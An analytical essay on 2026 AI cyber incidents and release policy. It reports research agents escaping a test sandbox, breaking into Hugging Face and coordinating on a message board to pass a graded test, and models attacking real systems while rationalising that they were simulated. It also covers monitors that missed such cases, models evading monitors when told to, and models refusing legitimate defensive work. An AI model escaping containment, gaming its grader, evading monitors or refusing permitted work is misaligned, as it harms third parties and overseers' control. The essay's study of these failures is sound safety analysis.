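In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents shared what they found on an improvised message board. Nobody had told them to do any of this, and they were mostly looking for a way to pass the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

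The test encouraged the agents to keep trying. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

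OpenAI had run the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down, but they weren't running during these tests. The current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

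People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The agents' first message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the staff who responded rebuilt the affected system without knowing why the messages mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

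OpenAI had made the crucial observation about six weeks earlier, but it never reached the people who could have stopped the tests. This failure damages the learning claim more than the break-in itself does.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so what outsiders know about the missed signs in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI. The company later widened its own review. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

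### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records and find that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the company had left the connection open by mistake. As in OpenAI's tests, the cyber safeguards were off.

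In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

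Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures, partly because it took the model's stated beliefs at face value. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This correction matters for the next model because closing the internet connection would prevent the same accident but wouldn't change how the model reasons.

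The exercises were part of Anthropic's testing before release, yet the company acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company for not noticing an April breach for roughly three months and for starting its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The longest delay was about seven months, for the fourth incident, which dated from January and which Anthropic found only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed that incident. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no other case as serious.

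Anthropic then checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the checks in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that check actions and network traffic are therefore a necessary backup.

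In both companies' incidents, effective safeguards existed but were not in use where the models were running. Anthropic had a similar gap outside cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months.

### Pauses, new rules and a shelved model

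After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or testing. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. If the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

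Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it stopped using the riskier environments in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

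Outside companies that test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards now have to follow rules. They should confirm that the environment has no internet access, the task has a solution and a monitor is watching in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone leaves the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may treat everything else it was told as unreliable.

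OpenAI had another incident in September despite the new controls. About three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

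One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but they released a new version with the fix only after OpenAI reported the flaw. The test of OpenAI's own containment therefore also helped people who had never used its models.

Towards the end of the September pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI apparently applied one of the main lessons of July by giving up the release. GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a model that OpenAI had praised for respecting its limits, so if the report is right, a newer version does not automatically keep its predecessor's good behaviour. By the end of November, customers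 could use GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed from other pauses because the government imposed it. Anthropic confirmed that export controls caused the withdrawal, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Testing newer models for the old failures

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a new test with honeypots, fake targets meant to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Both models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often customers would see this behaviour.

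This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced one failure, but Astra has others. AISI found that Astra attacked software outside its task in almost 30% of simulated runs, which shows that a zero on one test can reveal little about how a model will do on another. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller improvement on a broader test. Across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overview also says that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see, but probably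 not all of it, because the monitors also look at actions.

In a separate follow-up test of OpenAI's specialised models, the company reported unauthorised behaviour rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so a good result on a similar test is less surprising than it would be on an unfamiliar one.

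The two pairs of results don't form a trend because the set-ups were different. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 5.51% is not evidence that it behaved ten times better than Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% is not evidence that it behaved worse than Astra. A rate of 0.07% is about one failure in 1,400 attempts. Developers run cyber tests many thousands of times, and 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about seven failures.

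Anthropic's own follow-up showed more room for improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how worried to be.

### Where the lessons came from

The newer model did better in each of these comparisons, so developers can clearly learn from failures, but whether they learn from releases is a separate question. The table lists the main lessons the two companies have described.

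| Lesson | Where it came from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks often worked on GPT-5.6 Sol | Pre-release testing with automated attackers | OpenAI trained Astra to resist them |
| Fable 5 blocked too much security work | Public use | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer cybersecurity requests |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber refused legitimate research | Partner use | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less |
| Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards | Pre-release monitoring of training | Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks |
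| Staff needed a way to catch unauthorised actions by Astra | Limited internal use | OpenAI built a similar monitor for customers' use |
| Agents turned to attacks when they couldn't solve a task | Internal accident | OpenAI began rewarding models for stopping safely |
| Monitors didn't cover internal tests | Internal accident | OpenAI made monitoring compulsory |
| One configuration mistake could expose the internet | Accident at an outside test company | Anthropic set rules for testers |
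| Agents could still escape OpenAI's research systems | Internal accident, then containment tests | OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened network limits |

Only two of the nine lessons came from the public or from partners, and both led to looser restrictions. The lessons that led to stricter safeguards came from deliberate attacks, monitoring, internal use and accidents. This pattern fits the fact that researchers complain about restrictions and criminals don't.

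The table probably understates what developers learn from customers. A company has to explain a break-in to its victims, but it has good reasons not to describe a new kind of misuse in detail. OpenAI also builds some of its general safety tests from difficult conversations with real users. Still, the published evidence that testing and limited internal use lead to better protection is much stronger than the evidence that wide release does.

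Monitoring Astra is the best example in the table of iterative deployment working as intended. OpenAI first gave the model to a restricted group of staff, learned how to supervise it and then used a similar monitoring system for customers, all without needing a serious failure to prompt it.

A release that behaves better on known failures isn't necessarily safer overall. A model can be less likely to misbehave than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage when it does. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. During those months, the company had released several models and strengthened its controls.

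### Risks that begin in training

Critics object that a staged release controls who can use a finished model, but some of the worst risks arise earlier. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the research model had no outside users and OpenAI did not plan to give it any, so no choice of partners could have prevented the incident.

The behaviour can also begin in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Anthropic tested the link by training a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, that model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's normal models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations.

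Anthropic was already trying to remove such flaws before the incidents. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. But it had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI replies that it can contain the risk during training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that research settings differ from customer settings, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The company now trains its most advanced models offline, with several layers of isolation. It also gives staff access in stages. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and at first only a restricted group could do so.

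This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that staging a public release isn't enough by itself. It also depends on outsiders trusting containment that they have hardly been able to check. After its September tests, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

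Anthropic has agreed to a broader external investigation of its own breaches. METR will have at least eight weeks and can examine records from outside the period of the incidents. It can also speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

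## Whether early access gives defenders a useful head start

The case for giving defenders early access to a cyber-capable model depends on four claims: attackers will soon have similar abilities, defenders can find the same flaws first, the fixes will reach most machines in time, and early access won't itself arm attackers. The case is much weaker if any of these is false. For instance, finding flaws early achieves little if people don't install the patches, and there is no need to hurry if attackers will never catch up.

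The head start begins when the first defenders get the model. It ends when the developer releases the same abilities to everyone, someone steals or leaks the model, or a rival or open-weight model matches its abilities, whichever comes first. Of these, the developer chooses only the date of its own release.

In practice, it can be hard to say when defenders' head start ends. Anthropic released Fable 5 sixty-three days after announcing Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 blocked most hacking, so attackers gained little of the capability that Glasswing's members had. When a group got into Mythos Preview in April, defenders lost their head start over that group only, and it reportedly launched no attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate network, but OpenAI could still monitor its users and close their accounts. The developer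 of an open-weight model can't do either, so such a model is the most likely way for large numbers of attackers to catch up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

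AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time, so the upper end of the range is too low for that model. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

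Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published a newer estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. A third group, Lyptus Research, put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The groups used different tests, so the lag didn't necessarily grow between July and October. Half a year is a reasonable summary of all three estimates.

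Mythos Preview may take longer to match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places it around seven months ahead of the trend on the same kind of index. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026, and open-weight models, six or seven months behind, would do so in May or June 2027. Glasswing's first members would then have had a head start of more than a year. This rough calculation assumes steady progress, but AISI said in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the recent acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

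Attackers also need to be able to run the model. The weights of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.5 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that recommends 64 or more AI chips to run it and concludes that most people who have the weights can't use them. But attackers can rent a model cheaply. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older Claude models. Companies that rent out models can watch for misuse, so hardware requirements are probably a bigger obstacle for small criminal groups than for states, which can buy their own machines.

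### What open-weight models can do, and with how much help

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and open-weight models have come closer to the best closed models at the first step. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security problems and discovering vulnerabilities. SecureWorld's *Alert* went further and put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos on "targeted vulnerability-detection tasks".

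If "targeted" means that testers pointed a model at the right part of the code, they had already done much of the search, which may weaken that comparison. Anthropic, by contrast, used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 whole projects.

Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to improve at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested in July, was also weak at writing exploits but beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

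An open-weight model can write serious exploits if someone shows it where the flaws are. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but hadn't yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it built web pages that could copy files from a visitor's computer. The model worked without human input in an offline test environment, but the fixes helped it a great deal because each one revealed a flaw. Epoch couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, although it thought better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

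Open-weight models did worse than closed models on PHP2Shell, the name security researchers gave to the two PHP flaws that became public in October. The security company Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the best closed models adapted an existing exploit to a new target in hours, and that none of the open-weight models the company tried succeeded. Attackers with only open-weight models were therefore still at a disadvantage in the autumn, even with an exploit to start from. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

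### Attackers' use of AI in 2026

Attackers already use AI models weaker than Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) noted that they were using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, scout targets and develop malware faster. It added that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. Withholding the strongest model therefore limits what attackers can do with AI but doesn't stop them from using weaker models.

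Some attacks have gone well beyond phishing. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) relays reports that, by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that argues for more spending on AI in cyber operations, so it has an interest in making the threat look large. In December, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British department was probably the Department for Work and Pensions, which lost some online services for days after what Engadget called an AI-powered hack.

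These reports don't identify the models or explain what the AI contributed. An attacker might have used it to write one email or to run the whole operation. The reports are good evidence that attackers want these tools, but they don't show whether wider access to a restricted model would have made the attacks worse.

The security firm Dream Research found that attackers in one campaign that used PHP2Shell had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. It saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but Hacktron notes that it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

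Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. A few weeks before publishing *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because he considered GLM-5.3 just as capable and little had changed in the month or more since its weights came out. By 30 October, PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws had become public within a few days, and people were calling the month Black October. Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

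GLM-5.3 is a weaker test of Lambert's claim than he suggests. Six or seven months before its release was early 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Defenders had also spent the months since April patching, so supporters of early access would also have predicted a fairly quiet September. But Lambert is right that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone who uses Epoch's Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit the malicious page. Early access is therefore less urgent than the most alarming predictions implied, but it could still prevent a lot of damage.

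### Finding the same flaws first

Defenders with early access have found many flaws. Mythos Preview found an important one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, making a fake site look genuine. The flaw now has a patch.

It is harder to tell whether defenders find the flaws that attackers would have used. PHP2Shell suggests that they often do. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that people had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody could make it work until Calif and Wiz independently found the flaws with different models. If different models lead people to the same flaws, patching the flaws one model finds should also remove many that an attacker's model would find.

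This also means that attackers may find a flaw while defenders are still working on it. Amazon recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the public disclosure. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details, which may have come from a leak rather than an independent discovery.

Defenders also have to find nearly all the flaws in a program, because attackers need only one good one. The two rounds on Firefox showed that early access to one model can't make software safe from the next. But it can help defenders fix the flaws that are easiest to find, which are the ones that attackers with weaker models are most likely to discover. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) also recommends rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. That would protect against flaws nobody has found yet, but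 for a large program it would take much longer than half a year.

### How many machines get the fix in time

A simple calculation shows how the length of the head start and the speed of repair interact. Suppose defenders know about all the flaws on the first day and fixes reach machines at a constant rate, so that the same fraction of the remaining machines gets fixed each day. If the head start lasts A days and a machine waits m days on average, the share with the fix installed at the end is:

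1 − exp(−A/m)

Here exp is the exponential function. The values of m in this table are illustrative and don't describe any particular software. The two head starts correspond to AISI's 4 and 7 months.

| Head start (A) | Fixed, if m is 60 days | Fixed, if m is 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 86% | 49% |
| 210 days | 97% | 69% |

If 3,000 shops used the hypothetical web server and took 180 days on average to install the patch, about 1,540 would still be exposed after 120 days. Another 90 days would raise the share of protected shops by 20 percentage points. Cutting the average wait to 60 days would raise it by almost 38 points without extending the head start. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for patching as well as for searches.

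The formula is too optimistic in several ways. Defenders don't know about every flaw on the first day, and a flaw they find in the last week has only days to reach users as a fix. If they find flaws at a steady pace throughout the head start, the average share fixed by the end is:

1 − (m/A) × (1 − exp(−A/m))

With a 120-day head start, this lowers the shares from 86% to 57% and from 49% to 27%. With a 210-day head start, they fall to 72% and 41%. These figures exclude flaws that defenders never find.

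Some devices also never get an update. If a fifth of machines never get one, the 86% in the table becomes 69%, and no head start can raise it above 80%. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial equipment, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which often have fixed maintenance schedules or firmware that only the vendor can change. Old software has the same problem. Sundararajan reports that PHP's official patch didn't cover older versions, and that the volunteer Ondřej Surý helped provide updates for them.

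Well-managed computers are patched much faster than either column shows. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically gets an update to 90% of enrolled Windows devices within seven days. At a constant rate, the average wait would be about three days. For these machines, defenders need the head start mainly to find the flaw and write the patch, since installing it takes little time.

### When the patch gives the flaw away

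The calculation also assumes that attackers do nothing until the head start ends, but they can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes and then attack any unpatched machine. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day, because it has been public for some number of days.

Writing an exploit from a patch used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. For these patches, the median time between the public fix and the Firefox release that contained it was 19 days.

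Mythos Preview also wrote eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With Anthropic's safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, wrote two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, so the Firefox exploits wouldn't have been enough to take over a user's computer.

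Epoch's results with GLM-5.3 make the problem more serious because anyone can download that model. Attackers who are half a year behind at finding flaws may be only hours behind once a patch is public. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September, attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure. The flaw let outsiders read any file on the server, much like the missing check in the invented web server. The speed alone doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

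Software makers can shorten this dangerous period. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. It could also keep security fixes out of the public code until the update is ready, although this is harder for a project whose developers work in the open.

Details of PHP2Shell leaked before the patch was ready, so attackers didn't have to wait for it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that the maintainers had to schedule emergency fixes. On the day of the leak, OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew more attention to them. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

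Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. PHP2Shell is difficult to use because an exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next, and Wiz had seen no successful attacks in its own data. The leak took away most of the time defenders had left, but the difficulty of the exploit gave them back some of it, which they can't count on when a flaw is easier to exploit.

### Ways early access could help attackers

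Early users can misuse a model, lose control of it or have their accounts stolen. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", but considered the risks worth taking to help defenders. The published record mostly supports that judgment so far. The worst known break-ins by restricted models happened during the developers' own tests, and no published case shows an approved partner using its access for a criminal attack. However, developers have little incentive to publicise such a case.

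Early access also produces patches. Each patch protects everyone who installs it, but it could also help an attacker with a weaker model find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. Publishing the patch is still better than leaving the flaw open if attackers would soon have found it anyway. Publishing makes less sense when only the strongest model could find the flaw and nobody will update the software. In that case, defenders may do better to take the affected devices off the internet before they publish anything.

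Wide access may also help attackers by letting other developers train weaker models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios reported this only as a claim, and Z.ai didn't respond to its request for comment. If the claim is true, releasing a model to the public helps rival developers catch up. Restricting the model to a few partners would then lengthen defenders' head start, because fewer people could collect its answers.

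### Releasing at once, in stages or much later

A developer that releases a new model to everyone immediately doesn't have to choose which defenders deserve it. Small companies and independent researchers get it on the same day as Microsoft. This is a good policy when attackers can already download an equally capable model, because restricting access would mainly slow down defenders.

Releasing a model to everyone at once is a poor choice if the model is well ahead of what attackers have. Defenders get no head start, so the flaws that only this model can find have no fixes on the first day. An attacker can start using the model the same day, while a hospital may need months to install the resulting patches. Strong safeguards could change this but, as with Fable 5, they would also keep the model's hacking abilities from most defenders.

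Withholding the model for much longer could leave defenders with no head start, because a developer can't delay its rivals' releases. If nobody outside the company uses the model for a year, and an open-weight model catches up after six months, defenders will start looking for flaws at the same time as attackers. Longer withholding makes more sense if the developer uses the model to find flaws for others, or if it expects rivals to need years to catch up. Current evidence on open-weight models gives little reason to expect so long a lag.

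Staged release is meant to let defenders use the time before attackers catch up. In April, OpenAI called its version "controlled acceleration" and rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few organisations. It said advanced cyber-capable AI would "almost certainly" spread around the world, which is a good reason to give more defenders access quickly.

Early access helps defenders only if the stages are long enough for them to fix their machines. Google gave its Fairwind partners 13 days with Gemini 4 Argon. Under the constant-rate formula, that would be enough to fix 19% of machines if the average wait for a fix were 60 days, and 7% if it were 180. Glasswing's 63 days before Fable 5 would be enough to fix 65% and 30%, respectively. A head start of under two weeks is useful for little besides an emergency patch to a cloud service, whose owner can update every server itself.

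Open-weight developers can stage their releases too. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The weights were public by September, within weeks of the August announcement, so the delay gave defenders only a little more time. But it shows that the lag depends partly on open-weight developers' decisions. A longer delay would have helped defenders everywhere, including those Anthropic and OpenAI had turned away.

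For models like Mythos Preview and Astra, a staged release lasting several months is the best of the three options. It should start with those who can fix widely used code and expand well before open-weight models are likely to catch up. OpenAI announced Astra's release in September 2026. If open-weight models trail Astra by 4 to 7 months, the lag given by AISI, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027.

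## Who gets access, who decides and who profits

When a staged release lasts several months, some defenders have access to the model while others wait. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly about how many should have to wait. *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (Williams, 2026) described their approaches that April as sharply different.

### A small start or many defenders

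OpenAI argued for broad access in its April action plan. It wrote that limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners" misses the central problem, that attackers won't wait and will use whatever tools they can get. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

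Part of Anthropic's case for a limited release came from its own staff. In early March, Nicholas Carlini told an audience of security experts that he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit critical flaws in Linux and in Ghost, a web-publishing program. He had never found a flaw in either before. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", Fortune (2026) reported. The best reason to start small is that a developer can expand access later but can't undo a wide release.

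The two companies were also arguing about different models. In April, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and when it later gave Astra that rating, it also began with a small release. Even in April, OpenAI restricted access more than Matin's remark suggests. It first released its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted users, and Axios reported that the company wasn't yet offering it to US government agencies.

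Anthropic moved in the other direction, from a list of partners to a programme that takes applications. In the spring, TechInformed described both companies as converging on "gated distribution", and that description is even more accurate now. Both offer their newest restricted models to a few customers first, take applications for wider access, and require more from applicants who want fewer restrictions.

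Anthropic and OpenAI have almost swapped positions on access for individuals. Anthropic now lets an independent researcher who has reported forty flaws apply for a tier that includes Mythos, while OpenAI, which argued for broad access, offers the same researcher Daybreak Blue at most.

### The defenders who wait

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. The models refused because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, so the staff used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions.

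OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after Hugging Face had needed the help. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for an application but still a long wait during a break-in. Organisations therefore have to apply before they are attacked, and those with no security staff are the least likely to think of applying.

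The US cybersecurity agency CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview when Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* asked in the spring, although Anthropic had briefed the agency before the release. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that high token costs and shifting access rules made it practically impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently.

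The best reply to Delangue comes from experts who told Axios, in the same article, that companies can defend themselves against AI-driven attacks without the most advanced models. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd made a similar point in CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, writing that "the bottleneck was never the AI model" and that organisations have bigger problems managing the flaws they already know about.

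This is a good reply for the 80-bed hospital, which needs patches and a well-configured network more than Mythos, but a poor one for a volunteer who maintains widely used code. She can fix what a strong model finds, and attackers will search her project with the best model they can get. AI developers should therefore give access to maintainers like her ahead of many large companies that only run other people's software.

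OpenAI's action plan proposes using security companies and other intermediaries to reach the many small hospitals, schools and water utilities that can't operate these models themselves. This spreads the benefits but gives attackers a new target. TechInformed cited a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote management tools, which service providers use to run their customers' computers, accounted for 26% of detections. An attacker who took over a provider that had a cyber-capable model could reach all of its customers and might also be able to use the model.

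### What researchers say about refusals

The Vanguard USA (2026) relayed TechCrunch's November report of complaints about Daybreak Blue's limits but named none of the researchers. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarised an earlier TechCrunch article that included complaints from named researchers. That article appeared in July, before Daybreak Blue existed, so these researchers were describing ordinary models and the programmes that preceded Blue.

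Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, complained that the models' answers were inconsistent and that the limits seemed to change from day to day, even for approved users. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, he thought this was driving serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. He wanted more open access, with penalties for people who abuse it.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that a suspected flaw may be impossible to reach or may work only in a rare configuration, and that the way to find out is to try exploiting it, as InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported. A model that refuses to write exploits can therefore leave a defender with a list of flaws and no way to tell which to fix first.

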